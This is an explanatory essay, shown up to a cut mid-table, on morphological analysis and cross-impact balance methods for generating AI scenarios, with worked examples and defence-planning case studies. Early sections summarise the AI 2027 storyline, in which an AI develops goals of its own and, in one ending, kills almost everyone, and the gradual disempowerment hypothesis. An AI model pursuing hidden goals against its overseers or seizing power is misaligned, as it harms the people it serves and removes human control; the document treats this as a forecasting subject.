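# Morphological analysis and cross-impact balance methods for generating AI futures

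## What problem do these methods address?

Morphological analysis and cross-impact balance analysis (CIB) are methods for building scenarios, which are descriptions of how the future might turn out. Planners have used them on topics such as energy and defence, and more recently a few researchers have applied them to artificial intelligence.

Both methods build scenarios from drivers and their states. A driver is a factor that shapes the future under study, such as the speed of AI progress. Each driver has a few alternative states, such as "fast" and "gradual". A scenario combines one state from each driver, and a storyline is the narrative that someone writes from it. Terms vary between studies. For example, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, call drivers "dimensions" and states "conditions".

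Most AI scenarios come from less systematic methods, either writing one detailed story or picking two drivers and drawing a grid. Both are reasonable but can mislead.

### One detailed story

The best-known storyline about AI is *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research during 2027, and China steals its model. After signs that the AI has goals of its own, a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. The story then splits into a "race" ending, in which the AI kills almost everyone in 2030, and a "slowdown" ending, in which the company gets its systems under control in time.

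The team wrote the story one period at a time until it reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started over. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It calls the result its best guess and one of many possible futures. In November 2025 it added a note that 2027 had been its most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), though its median estimates were somewhat later.

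In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said that specific statements give people something to argue with, though vague ones are more likely to be true. The story therefore gives its AI one particular set of goals, which he recalled the team rating at perhaps 10% or 20% likely. A storyline also soon becomes hard to change. Moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have required so much rewriting that the team changed little once its numerical forecasts came in.

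Lifland also described a subtler problem. If each month has a 3% chance of some wild event, a writer who picks the most likely outcome month by month will never include one, yet the chance of at least one over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. The resulting scenario is calmer than the future probably will be. More storylines would help, but they take time to write. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that with unlimited time the team would have portrayed a whole spread of futures.

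Readers can also misjudge how probable a scenario is. An event together with a cause can never be more probable than the event alone (P(A and B) ≤ P(B)). Tversky and Kahneman tested whether forecasters follow this rule. They questioned 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The geometric mean was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, more than three times as high. Estimates for a 30% fall in American oil consumption were also higher when it was combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices, at 0.36% compared with 0.22% for the fall alone.

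Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge the probability of an effect given its cause than the probability of both together, and that the first, higher figure then anchors their estimate of the second. They add that scenarios bias people towards outcomes with one likely route, such as a plan succeeding, over equally probable outcomes with many unlikely routes, such as the plan failing at some step. This second bias may matter a good deal for AI, because a loss of control that could happen in many mundane ways is hard to tell as a story.

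Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of the question, as does someone reading a storyline. The forum post *Burdensome Details* applies the finding to futurists and their detailed future histories, and points out that people who correct themselves when comparing versions side by side have not fixed the general problem. The experiment tested one-line forecasts for the following year, so it does not measure how much a long AI storyline sways readers. Tversky and Kahneman also thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible. Lifland counts it as a merit that a scenario "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument, and it is one as long as readers do not treat that feeling as a measure of how likely the scenario is.

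### Two axes, four futures

The two-axis matrix gives up some of that detail for contrast. A team picks the two drivers it considers most important and uncertain, gives each two opposite states, and crosses them to produce four scenarios. The team then writes a storyline for each.

*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), uses two drivers of this kind. The first is whether AI-automated research drives rapid growth in capability or progress levels off. The second is whether the most advanced systems come from one dominant actor or several competitors. Even these scenarios fit the grid only loosely. The study has five core scenarios, each with two endings, and CFG acknowledges that the axes are not precisely defined and that each scenario's position on them is approximate.

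A two-axis grid keeps people from believing in a single future, but it systematically varies only the two drivers on its axes. Others, such as labour markets, public opinion and the tax base, may appear in the storylines, but each writer fills them in to suit the cell. With ten relevant drivers, 45 pairs might interact (10 × 9 ÷ 2), and the grid shows only one of them.

Even that one pair gets little scrutiny, because the method treats all four cells alike. If automated research favors whoever starts first, fast progress may itself concentrate development. A scenario with fast progress spread among many developers would then need an explanation, but the method doesn't require one.

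### Counting the combinations

The alternative is to keep more drivers, but the number of scenarios then grows quickly because it is the product of the number of states each driver has. Two drivers with two states each give 2 × 2 = 4 scenarios. Ten drivers with three states each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049. Kilian and colleagues use 14 drivers, ten with three states and four with four states, which gives 3¹⁰ × 4⁴ = 15,116,544.

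| Drivers | States per driver | Scenarios | Pairs of drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 256 | 6 |
| 10 | 3 | 59,049 | 45 |
| 14 (Kilian and colleagues) | 3 or 4 | 15,116,544 | 91 |

A morphological box is a table of drivers and the possible states of each. Ten drivers with three states each produce 59,049 scenarios, which are too many to think through one by one. At a minute each, they would take about 123 eight-hour days. But the same drivers have only 405 pairs of states belonging to different drivers (45 × 9), or 810 if the direction of influence matters, and a small group can judge those in a day or two. In both methods, people judge the pairs and a computer applies their judgements to every combination.

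The number of scenarios is also a reason to be cautious about believing any one of them. If the states of each driver cover every possibility without overlapping, exactly one of the 59,049 scenarios will come true, so their average probability is below 0.002%. A scenario from a morphological box is just as much a conjunction as a storyline is, and it deserves no more credence because a computer generated it. The advantage is that the set of scenarios depends less on which stories came to mind first. However, people still have to choose the drivers and states, and their choices can also favour a story they already prefer.

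### The gaps in AGI forecasting

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, April 2026) reviews the state of the field for the research organisation RAND. It uses "AGI" to mean roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models drafted most of the text, and the RAND researchers directed, checked and revised it.

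The review finds the foundations immature. Nobody can score forecasters on the arrival of AGI, because no such forecast has resolved. Single teams or individuals built the influential models, and outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or test other assumptions. Forecasts are also of limited use for decisions, because an official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given policy would change that chance. Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners use forecasts to structure a range of scenarios and then prepare for that range.

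The value of detailed storylines remains disputed. Supporters argue that concrete steps force critics to identify the step they find implausible, while sceptics answer that individually plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole. The sceptics are right about probability, since eight steps that are each 80% likely given the ones before have only about a 17% chance of all happening. The supporters' point still holds, because it is useful to learn which step a critic finds weak.

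The gap that matters most here is between technology and society, because no model with validated parameters links what AI can do to how society changes. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed, and when measurable social change begins. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, and AI may or may not repeat that lag. Sarma and colleagues recommend bringing in economists and organisational researchers, and suggest exploratory scenario modelling as a supplement, citing Kilian, Ventura and Bailey. They don't mention morphological analysis or CIB by name, although the study they cite uses a morphological method.

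A single citation is weak support for a method. Morphological analysis and CIB also rely on expert judgement, so they would not supply the missing parameters. They would at least require people to write down, for each pair of changes, their assumptions about how one affects the other.

### Harm that comes from structure

Those assumptions matter most when no single event causes the harm. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) objects to the usual division of AI risks into misuse, where a person applies a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. Both categories direct attention to the last step in a causal chain. The paper proposes a structural perspective to complement them. Structural AI risk is harm that arises from how AI changes incentives and institutions, rather than from a single accident or misuse.

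Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the European railway system before the First World War as a historical example. Interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, which may have contributed to the outbreak and scope of the war, though historians still debate this. The trains worked as designed and nobody misused them. To recognise such cases, Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether the level of risk would fall if one agent had behaved differently. If it would stay much the same, it makes more sense to study the underlying conditions than the event that triggered the harm.

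AI and the conditions around it influence each other. If AI got better at tracking submarines and missiles, a state could become unsure of its ability to retaliate and so escalate early in a crisis, even if no AI took part in the fighting. Market and career pressures also shape AI systems. Before Uber's fatal self-driving crash in 2018, the car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would look bad beside competitors' cars. That crash was also an accident, so the categories of accident and structural risk overlap. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that "structural risk" has vague boundaries if it means risks in which structural causes are especially important.

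Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They hypothesise that people will lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI replaces their participation. They argue that these systems currently serve human interests because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. About 60% of American GDP goes to pay for labour. If AI does the work more cheaply, the systems will no longer depend on people, and people's ability to steer them will weaken, without any AI having to seize power.

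States regulate markets and culture influences governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that these channels carry harmful influence as readily as helpful influence. They cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one system can also create a problem in another. If a state taxes AI profits and pays its citizens an income, they keep their purchasing power, but the state no longer needs their taxes and they now need its payments. Citizens with less political influence then find it harder to defend their economic position, so the changes in the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another. Competition also pushes companies and governments to adopt AI, whatever their competitors do.

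The case rests on mechanisms and historical parallels, such as states that depend on oil revenue and are less accountable to their citizens. It is still unclear how strong the links are, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves call for ways to detect and measure the loss of influence.

The dispute can be described with three drivers: human participation in the economy, in the state and in culture. Each driver has two states, high and low, which gives eight scenarios. According to the hypothesis, mixed scenarios, such as low participation in the economy but high in the other two, tend not to last. Defenders of checks and balances think some of them do. A two-axis grid would have to drop one of the three drivers, and a single storyline would follow only one path among the eight scenarios.

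### Where the two methods come from

The tools for such problems are much older than the debate about AI. Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss astronomer working in California, developed morphological analysis from the 1940s and applied it to jet and rocket engines. He listed the possible forms of each component so that he could examine unfamiliar combinations as well as familiar ones. In 1968 Theodore Gordon and H. Hayward published an early form of cross-impact analysis, in which experts estimated how one event would change the probability of others. In 2001 Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle, a German researcher, devised cross-impact balance (CIB), which replaces those probabilities with simple scores for promoting and hindering influences.

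In morphological analysis, experts judge whether each pair of states can coexist, which rules out every scenario containing an incompatible pair. In cross-impact balance (CIB), experts score how strongly each state promotes or hinders every state of the other drivers, which leaves only the scenarios whose states support one another.

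## How does a morphological box generate futures?

Zwicky's procedure has five steps (Johansen, *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*, 2018). A team states its question as exactly as it can, breaks the question into drivers with a few states each, and sets these out in a morphological box. It then removes scenarios that contradict themselves and picks the most useful of the rest. Zwicky called this "totality research". Because the team starts with every combination of states, a strange future stays in until someone gives a reason to remove it.

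Searching the box is the laborious part, and Zwicky had to do it by hand. The Swedish Defence Research Agency developed software for the method in 1995. Tom Ritchey, a former research director at the agency, contributed most to the current version, general morphological analysis. In *General Morphological Analysis*, Ritchey (2002) calls the pair-by-pair search cross-consistency assessment.

### Drivers and states

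Take the question of how AI might change what people live on and how much say they have over their government. A small box for it could have four drivers with two states each:

| AI capability | Main source of income | Main source of state revenue | Citizens' political influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| moderate | human work | wages | strong |
| high | AI-run capital | AI firms | weak |

"AI-run capital" means machines and businesses that AI operates and whose owners collect the income. The box holds 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 scenarios.

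Johansen, following a guide by Maria Stenström, wants drivers to be independent of each other and also to have many connections. These requirements are compatible if "independent" means that no driver repeats another under a different name, and "connected" means that the state of one driver limits the state of another in the real world. Income and state revenue meet both requirements. Income limits revenue because governments tax what people and companies earn, but it doesn't fully determine revenue because governments can choose which earners to tax.

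The states of each driver should cover every possibility and overlap as little as possible. Johansen suggests fixing the two extremes first and then deciding how many steps to put between them. The example box doesn't cover every possibility, because a government could get most of its revenue from oil rather than from wages or AI firms. A real study would need a third state, perhaps "other". The word "main" prevents overlap, since a government can tax both wages and AI firms but only one of them can bring in more revenue.

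### Judging every pair

Only states that belong to different drivers need comparing. If the drivers have s₁, s₂, … sₙ states, the number of pairs is

½ × [(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)² − (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)]

Squaring the total number of states counts every pair of states, subtracting the square of each driver's number of states removes pairs within the same driver, and halving corrects for counting each pair twice. The example box has eight states, so the team must make ½ × (64 − 16) = 24 judgements.

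For a box this small, that is more work than reading the 16 scenarios, and judging pairs saves effort only in larger ones.

For each pair of states, the team asks whether both could hold in the same future. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, distinguishes logical, empirical and normative grounds for rejecting a pair.

A logical contradiction follows from the meaning of the words, so nobody needs evidence to see it. In the 1990s, for example, the Swedish agency built a box on the future of the country's bomb shelters. One policy in it gave everybody the same quality of shelter, which contradicts another policy that gave priority to the largest cities alone.

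An empirical exclusion rests on what people know about the world. In a disaster-planning box from Kobe, Japan, the team ruled out preventing earthquakes, though Ritchey adds that this holds only for the present. Such judgements can go out of date, which matters in a field that changes as fast as AI.

A normative exclusion removes a combination because it would be wrong or unwise. Swedish fire chiefs and engineers ruled out giving rescue services specialised equipment without the training to use it, although a government could do so.

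Ritchey has teams make logical and empirical judgements first, so that they find out what is possible before arguing about what is desirable. For a box of AI futures, it is probably safest to exclude nothing on normative grounds. A team has good reason to plan against a scenario it finds unacceptable, and it can't do so if the scenario has been excluded.

Besides yes and no, Ritchey uses a middle mark for pairs that are possible but unlikely or far-fetched. He warns against scales finer than the team's knowledge supports. He wants someone to record the reason for each judgement immediately, because clients will ask about it later and people forget.

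### One exclusion and its consequences

Suppose the team rules out one pair of states in the example box: income mainly from AI-run capital and government revenue mainly from taxing wages. A government can hardly fund itself by taxing wages when they are a minor part of what people earn. Excluding a pair removes 1/(sᵢ × sⱼ) of the full box, where sᵢ and sⱼ are the numbers of states of the two drivers. Here each driver has two states, so the exclusion removes 1/(2 × 2) of the 16 scenarios, or 4, and leaves 12.

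Whether the pair is impossible depends on the definitions. If wages made up 45% of all income, AI-run capital could be the main source of income while a government that taxed capital lightly still raised most of its money from wages. The exclusion is sound only if "AI-run capital" means that wages have shrunk to a small share, and then the driver needs another state for the range in between. Ritchey calls cross-consistency assessment a "garbage detector" because a team usually finds on its first attempt that some of its concepts are too vague to judge and has to redefine them. For simplicity, the example keeps its two states and takes "AI-run capital" to mean that wages are a small share of income.

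Beginners tend to exclude too much. Someone might also rule out high AI capability together with revenue from wages, reasoning that very capable AI takes over work and erodes the tax base. But Ritchey's rule is to judge only direct links, and this one runs through income, a driver the team has already dealt with. Four scenarios contain the pair. Two have already been excluded, and this exclusion would remove the other two. In those remaining two, AI is highly capable but people still live by their own work, perhaps because the law reserves certain jobs for them, an outcome some governments might want to aim for.

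Wrongly excluding even a small share of pairs can remove many plausible scenarios, because a single excluded pair removes every scenario that contains it. With ten drivers, each scenario contains 45 pairs. If experts wrongly ruled out one pair in fifty at random, a scenario that should survive would have only about a 40% chance of doing so (0.98⁴⁵). Wrongly allowing a pair is usually a smaller mistake, because the implausible scenario stays in the set, where someone can notice it.

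### Using the scenarios that remain

The box keeps 12 of its 16 scenarios, or 75%, whereas Ritchey finds that most boxes keep between 1% and 10%. Boxes about the long-term future often keep far more, because experts can't confidently rule out much that lies decades away. A large remainder may therefore be the right result for AI, even if it is inconvenient.

A team can make the remaining scenarios usable by grouping similar ones. It can also fix one or more states and let the software show which states of the other drivers are still possible. Ritchey calls a box used this way an inference model. In the bomb-shelter study, users could fix the policy of equal shelter quality and see which choices it left open on the other issues.

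If income in the example box is set to AI-run capital, state revenue must come from AI firms. AI capability can still be moderate or high, and citizens' influence strong or weak, because no exclusion involves either driver. Ritchey advises teams to merge neighbouring states that receive the same judgements everywhere. Following this advice would merge "moderate" and "high" capability into a single state, so AI capability would no longer be a driver in the box.

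The team could avoid this by finding more pairs to exclude, such as moderate capability with an economy that runs mainly on AI. Excluding that pair would remove two more scenarios and leave ten. It would not address political influence, which can coexist with almost any economy, at least for a while.

### Norway's security challenges

Johansen describes the whole procedure as used in a study for Norway's Chief of Defence, which supplied scenarios for a 2007 defence review. A small group of experts asked what security challenges Norway might face, mainly from abroad, and broke the question into who acts, with what goal, by what method and with what means.

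| Driver | States |
|---|---|
| Actor (4) | state; network; business enterprise; individuals |
| Goal (4) | regime change; political concessions; military exercise or intelligence gathering; economic gain |
| Method (8) | military control of the entire territory; control of parts of it; denial of access; symbolic use of force; peacetime operations; attack on infrastructure or population; economic force; criminality |
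| Means (6) | large-scale military force; limited military force; large-scale non-military force; limited non-military force; economic sanctions; other |

The box holds 4 × 4 × 8 × 6 = 768 scenarios and 176 pairs. Only 12 scenarios, less than 2% of the box, remained after the pair judgements. Johansen sorted them into six classes: strategic attack, limited attack, coercive diplomacy, terrorist attack, criminality and peacetime military operations. The "terrorist attack" class covers three scenarios that differ only in whether a network or individuals carry out the attack and on what scale. Planners use the classes to decide what tasks the armed forces must be able to perform. They then write specific scenarios within a class to work out what forces those tasks require.

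The group's decision to rule out a state taking military control of the whole country had especially large consequences. Johansen acknowledges that states in general can do this, so the exclusion was an empirical judgement about Norway. The group could think of only one candidate, Russia, and concluded that it lacked the capacity, given how long it would need to build up its forces and how Norway and NATO could respond meanwhile. The excluded pair covers 1/(4 × 8) of the box, or 24 scenarios. The group also held that regime change required control of the entire territory, so every scenario with that goal was excluded too.

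Johansen defends the method by arguing that planners who reason forward from current trends tend to miss rare and extreme events, such as wars. Yet a judgement about Russia's capacity "today and in a foreseeable future" removed the most extreme scenario from the box. He does recommend a sensitivity analysis, in which the team changes its judgements and checks how the results differ. A reader who disagrees about Russia can also find the cell in the published matrix and change it, which is much harder to do with an assumption hidden in a storyline.

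The one-state-per-driver rule causes a different problem. A hostile government might combine sabotage, economic pressure and hired criminals, but each scenario has a single actor and a single method. Johansen mentions in passing that criminals may act on behalf of a state, but no scenario in the box includes this. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022), a later overview with the same title as the one from 2002, allows drivers whose states can hold at the same time, if the team defines them properly. That would suit methods of attack better, but it would produce a larger and less tidy set of scenarios.

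No one can be sure that a box is complete, either. Johansen writes that the 12 scenarios contain all possible security challenges to Norway, but concedes in his conclusion that there could be others outside the limits of the box. A box covers every combination of the states that people put into it, but it leaves out any driver that nobody thought of.

### Contradictions among three states

Pair judgements also let some impossible scenarios through. For example, a box might have three drivers: the income the state pays its citizens (large or small), taxes on AI firms (high or low), and taxes on wages (high or low). A large income is compatible with low taxes on AI firms if taxes on wages are high, and with low taxes on wages if taxes on AI firms are high. Both taxes can be low if the income is small. Every pair therefore passes, so the scenario with a large income and two low taxes passes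 too, even though no government could fund it for long without another source of money.

In *Visualizing General Morphological Analysis via Multidimensional Scaling*, a bachelor's thesis in computer science, Kempf (2015) measured the effect in a box about planning a holiday. The box has six drivers, including length, accommodation and cost, which give 16,200 scenarios and 397 pairs. Kempf ruled out 43 pairs, which left 4,641 scenarios. One of these, a stay of at least a week in an all-inclusive hotel for less than €500, is impossible even though any two of those three features can go together.

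Kempf next judged 678 sets of three states, taken from the drivers most likely to produce three-way contradictions, and ruled out 144. Only 1,786 scenarios remained, so about 62% of those that had passed the pair judgements contained a contradiction among three states. That share comes from one student's judgement of one small problem and could be much lower elsewhere. Kempf notes that the problem's drivers are not perfectly independent, which makes it a favourable case for finding such contradictions.

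Judging every set of three, then every set of four and so on, is impractical. In the holiday box, 5,645 sets of four and 8,152 sets of five remained after the pair judgements, both more than the number of complete scenarios. Kempf suggests checking only the trios of drivers that look suspicious. Six drivers form 20 trios and nine form 84, few enough to look through.

Kempf also argues that well-chosen drivers don't overlap, so few of these contradictions should arise. In policy problems, however, Ritchey wants to keep some drivers that conflict by definition, because they come from people with different aims and the team needs to see where those aims conflict. The bomb-shelter box took one such driver from a study of costs and technical feasibility and another from a government programme. Drivers such as jobs, taxes and political influence are at least as closely linked, so anyone building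 a box of AI futures should expect contradictions among three states and look for them.

### Reading whole scenarios

An older remedy is to read the scenarios that pass. Russell Rhyne made this a step in field anomaly relaxation, a variant of morphological analysis that he introduced in the 1970s. After judging the pairs, the team considers each remaining scenario as a whole and drops those that are incoherent. Rhyne found that this removes about half of the scenarios that passed the pair judgements, as Duczynski reports in *A Practitioner's Experience of Using Field Anomaly Relaxation (FAR) to Craft Futures*. That is close to Kempf's figure for the holiday box. Neither number comes from a controlled test, but together they suggest that a team shouldn't treat scenarios that pass the pair judgements as coherent until someone has read them.

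Reading every consistent scenario is not always feasible. Duczynski used the method with planners for Australian special forces, who condensed more than 60 possible drivers into seven, including political will, regional stability and technology. These gave 14,400 scenarios and 334 pairs of driver values, and 403 scenarios passed the consistency check. The group merged scenarios that differed by a single step on no more than three drivers, which left 46 clusters to read instead of 403 scenarios. Duczynski accepts that this made the exercise less pure.

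| Box | Scenarios | Pairs | Scenarios left after judging pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI example | 16 | 24 | 12 (75%) |
| Kempf, holidays | 16,200 | 397 | 4,641 (29%) |
| Duczynski, special forces | 14,400 | 334 | 403 (3%) |
| Johansen, Norway | 768 | 176 | 12 (2%) |

A small set of remaining configurations is easier to work with, but it isn't evidence that the box is accurate. The percentage that remains depends both on the problem and on how readily the experts judged pairs of values to be inconsistent.

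Field anomaly relaxation also puts the scenarios in order. Duczynski's group wrote the 46 clusters on sticky notes and moved them around a wall until they formed a tree, with branches leading from the present to different futures. Each step along a branch needed a plausible explanation. For example, continued forest burning in Malaysia and Indonesia could explain one step towards environmental catastrophe and a weaker economy. The tree shows how one situation might turn into another, which a morphological box alone does not. However, the group ordered the clusters entirely through discussion, with no rule for deciding which steps could happen, so a different group with the same 46 notes might well have built a different tree.

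### Coexistence without cause

A pair judgement has no direction. If a weak economy can coexist with political unrest, then unrest can coexist with a weak economy, and the team has not said whether either causes the other. Ritchey points out that the team therefore needs to fill in only half of the matrix.

Johansen considers the lack of causes an advantage. People are bad at foreseeing causal chains in politics, and he thinks mistaken ones are a major source of bias in scenarios. A defence planner can also prepare for a limited attack without knowing what would set it off. Ritchey similarly argues that causal models are of little use for many social and political problems, because the main factors are hard to measure and the people involved react to what they expect of one another. Experts may still use causal arguments when they discuss whether two states are compatible, but the matrix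 records only their conclusion.

That defence is fair for a catalogue of threats, but it works less well when the question is whether a situation would last. *General morphological analysis as a basic scientific modelling method* (Ritchey, 2018) puts the method on a par with system dynamics, a technique for simulating how quantities feed back on one another over time. The two may be comparable as ways of organising a problem, but a team with only a morphological box can't work out where a scenario is heading.

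One of the 12 scenarios left in the AI example combines high capability, income from AI-run capital, state revenue from AI firms and strong political influence for citizens. These conditions don't contradict each other, and a country could be in that position soon after AI took over most work, with its elections and courts intact. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis implies that the country would not stay there, while defenders of checks and balances think it could. Both sides can accept every pair judgement in the box, because they disagree about how strongly a state's source of revenue affects citizens' influence. To record that disagreement, they would have to score the box for causal influence, as cross-impact balance analysis does.

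## How does cross-impact balance analysis work?

Experts were quantifying causal influence decades before cross-impact balance analysis (CIB), but they used probabilities. The idea began with *Future*, a game that Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer designed in the mid-1960s and Kaiser Aluminum gave away as a promotional gift. Each card showed an event and its probability, and players rolled a 20-sided die to find out whether it happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how it changed the chances of other events, for example raising one by 10% and lowering another by 15%. Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, recalls that he and Hayward turned the game into a computer program in 1968.

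### Events that change each other's chances

Schindler's (1979) master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid*, describes how the program worked. Someone gives each event an initial probability, then estimates for each pair of events whether the first would make the second more or less likely, how strongly, and after what delay. The program takes one event and draws a random number to decide whether it happens. If it does, the program adjusts the probabilities of the undecided events. It repeats this process until every event is decided. After 1,000 such runs, the share of runs in which an event happened becomes its revised probability. Gordon and Hayward tried this on the past decision to deploy America's Minuteman missiles and on the future of transport.

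Their rule for adjusting a probability P can be written as

P′ = P + c × P × (1 − P)

where c lies between −1 and +1. It is positive if the first event helps the second, and closer to zero if the influence is weak or the first event comes late. The formula keeps every probability between 0 and 1, but another researcher, Selwyn Enzer, objected that it restricts how much can change. The largest possible shift is 25 percentage points, for an event that starts at 50%. An event that starts at 5% can never rise above 9.75%, however strongly another event favours it. That would be a serious flaw in a study of AI, where many of the worries are about unlikely events that a single development could make likely.

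Gordon and Hayward chose the formula partly for convenience and encouraged others to try alternatives. The version Gordon described in 1994 multiplies odds instead. An event with a 5% chance has odds of 1 to 19, so an influence that multiplies its odds by 19 raises its chance to 50%.

Enzer also criticised the assumption that an event has no effect on the others if it fails to happen. Suppose an expert gives an event a 50% chance partly because a second event might happen and make it more likely. If the second event does not happen in a run of the program, the first event's probability should be lower, but the program leaves it at 50%.

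A deeper difficulty is that probabilities constrain one another. If event n has a 50% chance and event m a 60% chance, they must happen together in at least 10 of every 100 possible futures. The probability of n given m therefore has to lie within limits:

(P(n) + P(m) − 1) / P(m) ≤ P(n given m) ≤ P(n) / P(m)

Here the limits are 0.17 and 0.83, so an expert who answers 0.9 contradicts an earlier answer. The 1968 program had no check for this. Later versions checked pairs, but that is not enough. Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2021), in *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*, point out that when experts give many estimates without guidance, there may be no set of scenario probabilities that fits them all. Someone then has to decide which estimate is most wrong.

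Gordon acknowledges other weaknesses. A study with 40 events needs 1,560 conditional probabilities, and he warns that "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high". Nobody had shown that people estimate conditional probabilities more accurately than ordinary ones. The method also considers events only in pairs, though combinations of three or more may matter.

In return, it shows how much one event changes the probability of another. In Gordon's example about the chemical industry, experts put the chance of declining returns on conventional research at 20%. When Gordon reran the program with greater government intervention as a certainty, that chance rose to 29%.

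### Scores in place of probabilities

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle devised CIB for a study of the liberalisation of Europe's electricity markets (Weimer-Jehle 2023, *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*). Critics of the older methods had argued that expert judgement was too rough to support complex calculations, and CIB simplifies both the judgements and the calculations. It replaces the older methods' events, which either happen or don't, with drivers that can each take several states. Experts score each influence, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes), and the software only adds the scores and compares the totals. It then lists the scenarios whose states support one another, without assigning them probabilities.

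This removes the problem of contradictory probabilities, because any table of scores is a valid matrix. But Gordon thought one of the main benefits of his method was that experts who gave impossible estimates found out and had to think again. An expert who fills in a CIB matrix carelessly gets no such warning. CIB can also only show which scenarios a policy would make consistent or inconsistent, not that it would raise a risk from 20% to 29%.

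The textbook argues for using a computer because human memory is limited. Ten drivers have 90 possible directed influences on one another, since each can affect the nine others. In practice about half of these matter, which leaves 45 to weigh at once. George Miller's 1956 paper estimated that people can reliably handle about seven items, and later research suggests the limit is lower.

Weimer-Jehle also cites the researcher Vanessa Schweizer, who draws a comparison with a long debate in psychology, begun by Paul Meehl in 1954, over whether experts or fixed rules better predict the outcomes of individual cases. The evidence favours the rules, which is encouraging but only limited support for CIB. Psychologists could check their predictions against what happened to patients or offenders, and nobody can yet do that for scenarios set decades ahead.

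### The matrix and the consistency rule

A cross-impact matrix lists every state of every driver twice, once as a row and once as a column. Rows exert influence and columns receive it. Write Cᵢⱼ(k, l) for the influence of state k of driver i on state l of driver j. In a scenario z, each driver i has one chosen state, zᵢ. The impact score of state l of driver j is then

θⱼ(l) = Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)

The score for state l is the sum of the entries in its column from the rows of all the states in the scenario. A driver does not influence itself, so its own row adds nothing.

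A scenario is consistent if, for every driver j and each of its states l,

θⱼ(zⱼ) ≥ θⱼ(l)

No driver may have another state with a higher impact score than the one chosen, though ties are allowed. The software can test every scenario this way, and a person can check any one of them by hand.

Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, uses the example of five people forming opinions on a statement about a public question. Each can agree, disagree or be indifferent, so there are 3⁵ = 243 scenarios. Tom thinks highly of Helen's opinion and gives some weight to Max's. Nancy pays some attention to Max, and to Helen only when Helen agrees with the statement. Helen listens only to Ray. Max listens to Tom and Nancy, but more to Nancy. Ray listens to Helen but is even keener to contradict Max.

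Suppose Ray and Helen agree, Nancy and Max disagree, and Tom is indifferent. Helen's view adds 3 to Tom's score for agreeing, and Max's view subtracts 2, so agreeing scores +1 for Tom. Indifference scores 0 for him and disagreeing scores −1. The scenario is inconsistent because indifference is not Tom's best-supported opinion. Nancy's disagreement is also inconsistent, because agreeing scores +1 for her and disagreeing scores −1.

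Only two of the 243 scenarios are consistent. In one, everybody is indifferent. In the other, Nancy and Max agree and the rest disagree. Unanimous agreement is inconsistent because Helen's agreement adds 2 to Ray's score for agreeing, but Max's subtracts 3.

Tom and Ray have the same opinion in both consistent scenarios, although neither influences the other directly. They are linked through other people, above all Helen. A team judging only whether Tom's and Ray's opinions could coexist would have had no reason to connect them. A consistent scenario can also be weak. When everybody is indifferent, all three possible opinions score zero for everyone but Ray, so the other four people's opinions count as consistent only because they tie with the alternatives.

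Weimer-Jehle's textbook compares a consistent scenario to a Nash equilibrium in game theory, where no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* also describes consistent scenarios as equilibria. An equilibrium need not be likely or desirable, and a matrix can have several.

### Scoring the four-driver box

The four-driver box from the previous section kept 12 of its 16 scenarios after the pair judgements. Scoring the influences narrows the set much further.

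The table gives each state's influence on the first state of every other driver. The influence on the second state is the opposite, so high capability's influence is −2 on income from work and +2 on income from AI-run capital.

| Influence of | on moderate capability | on income from work | on revenue from wages | on strong political influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate capability | – | +2 | 0 | 0 |
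| High capability | – | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Income from work | 0 | – | +2 | 0 |
| Income from AI-run capital | 0 | – | −2 | 0 |
| Revenue from wages | 0 | 0 | – | +2 |
| Revenue from AI firms | 0 | 0 | – | −1 |
| Strong political influence | 0 | +1 | 0 | – |
| Weak political influence | 0 | −1 | 0 | – |

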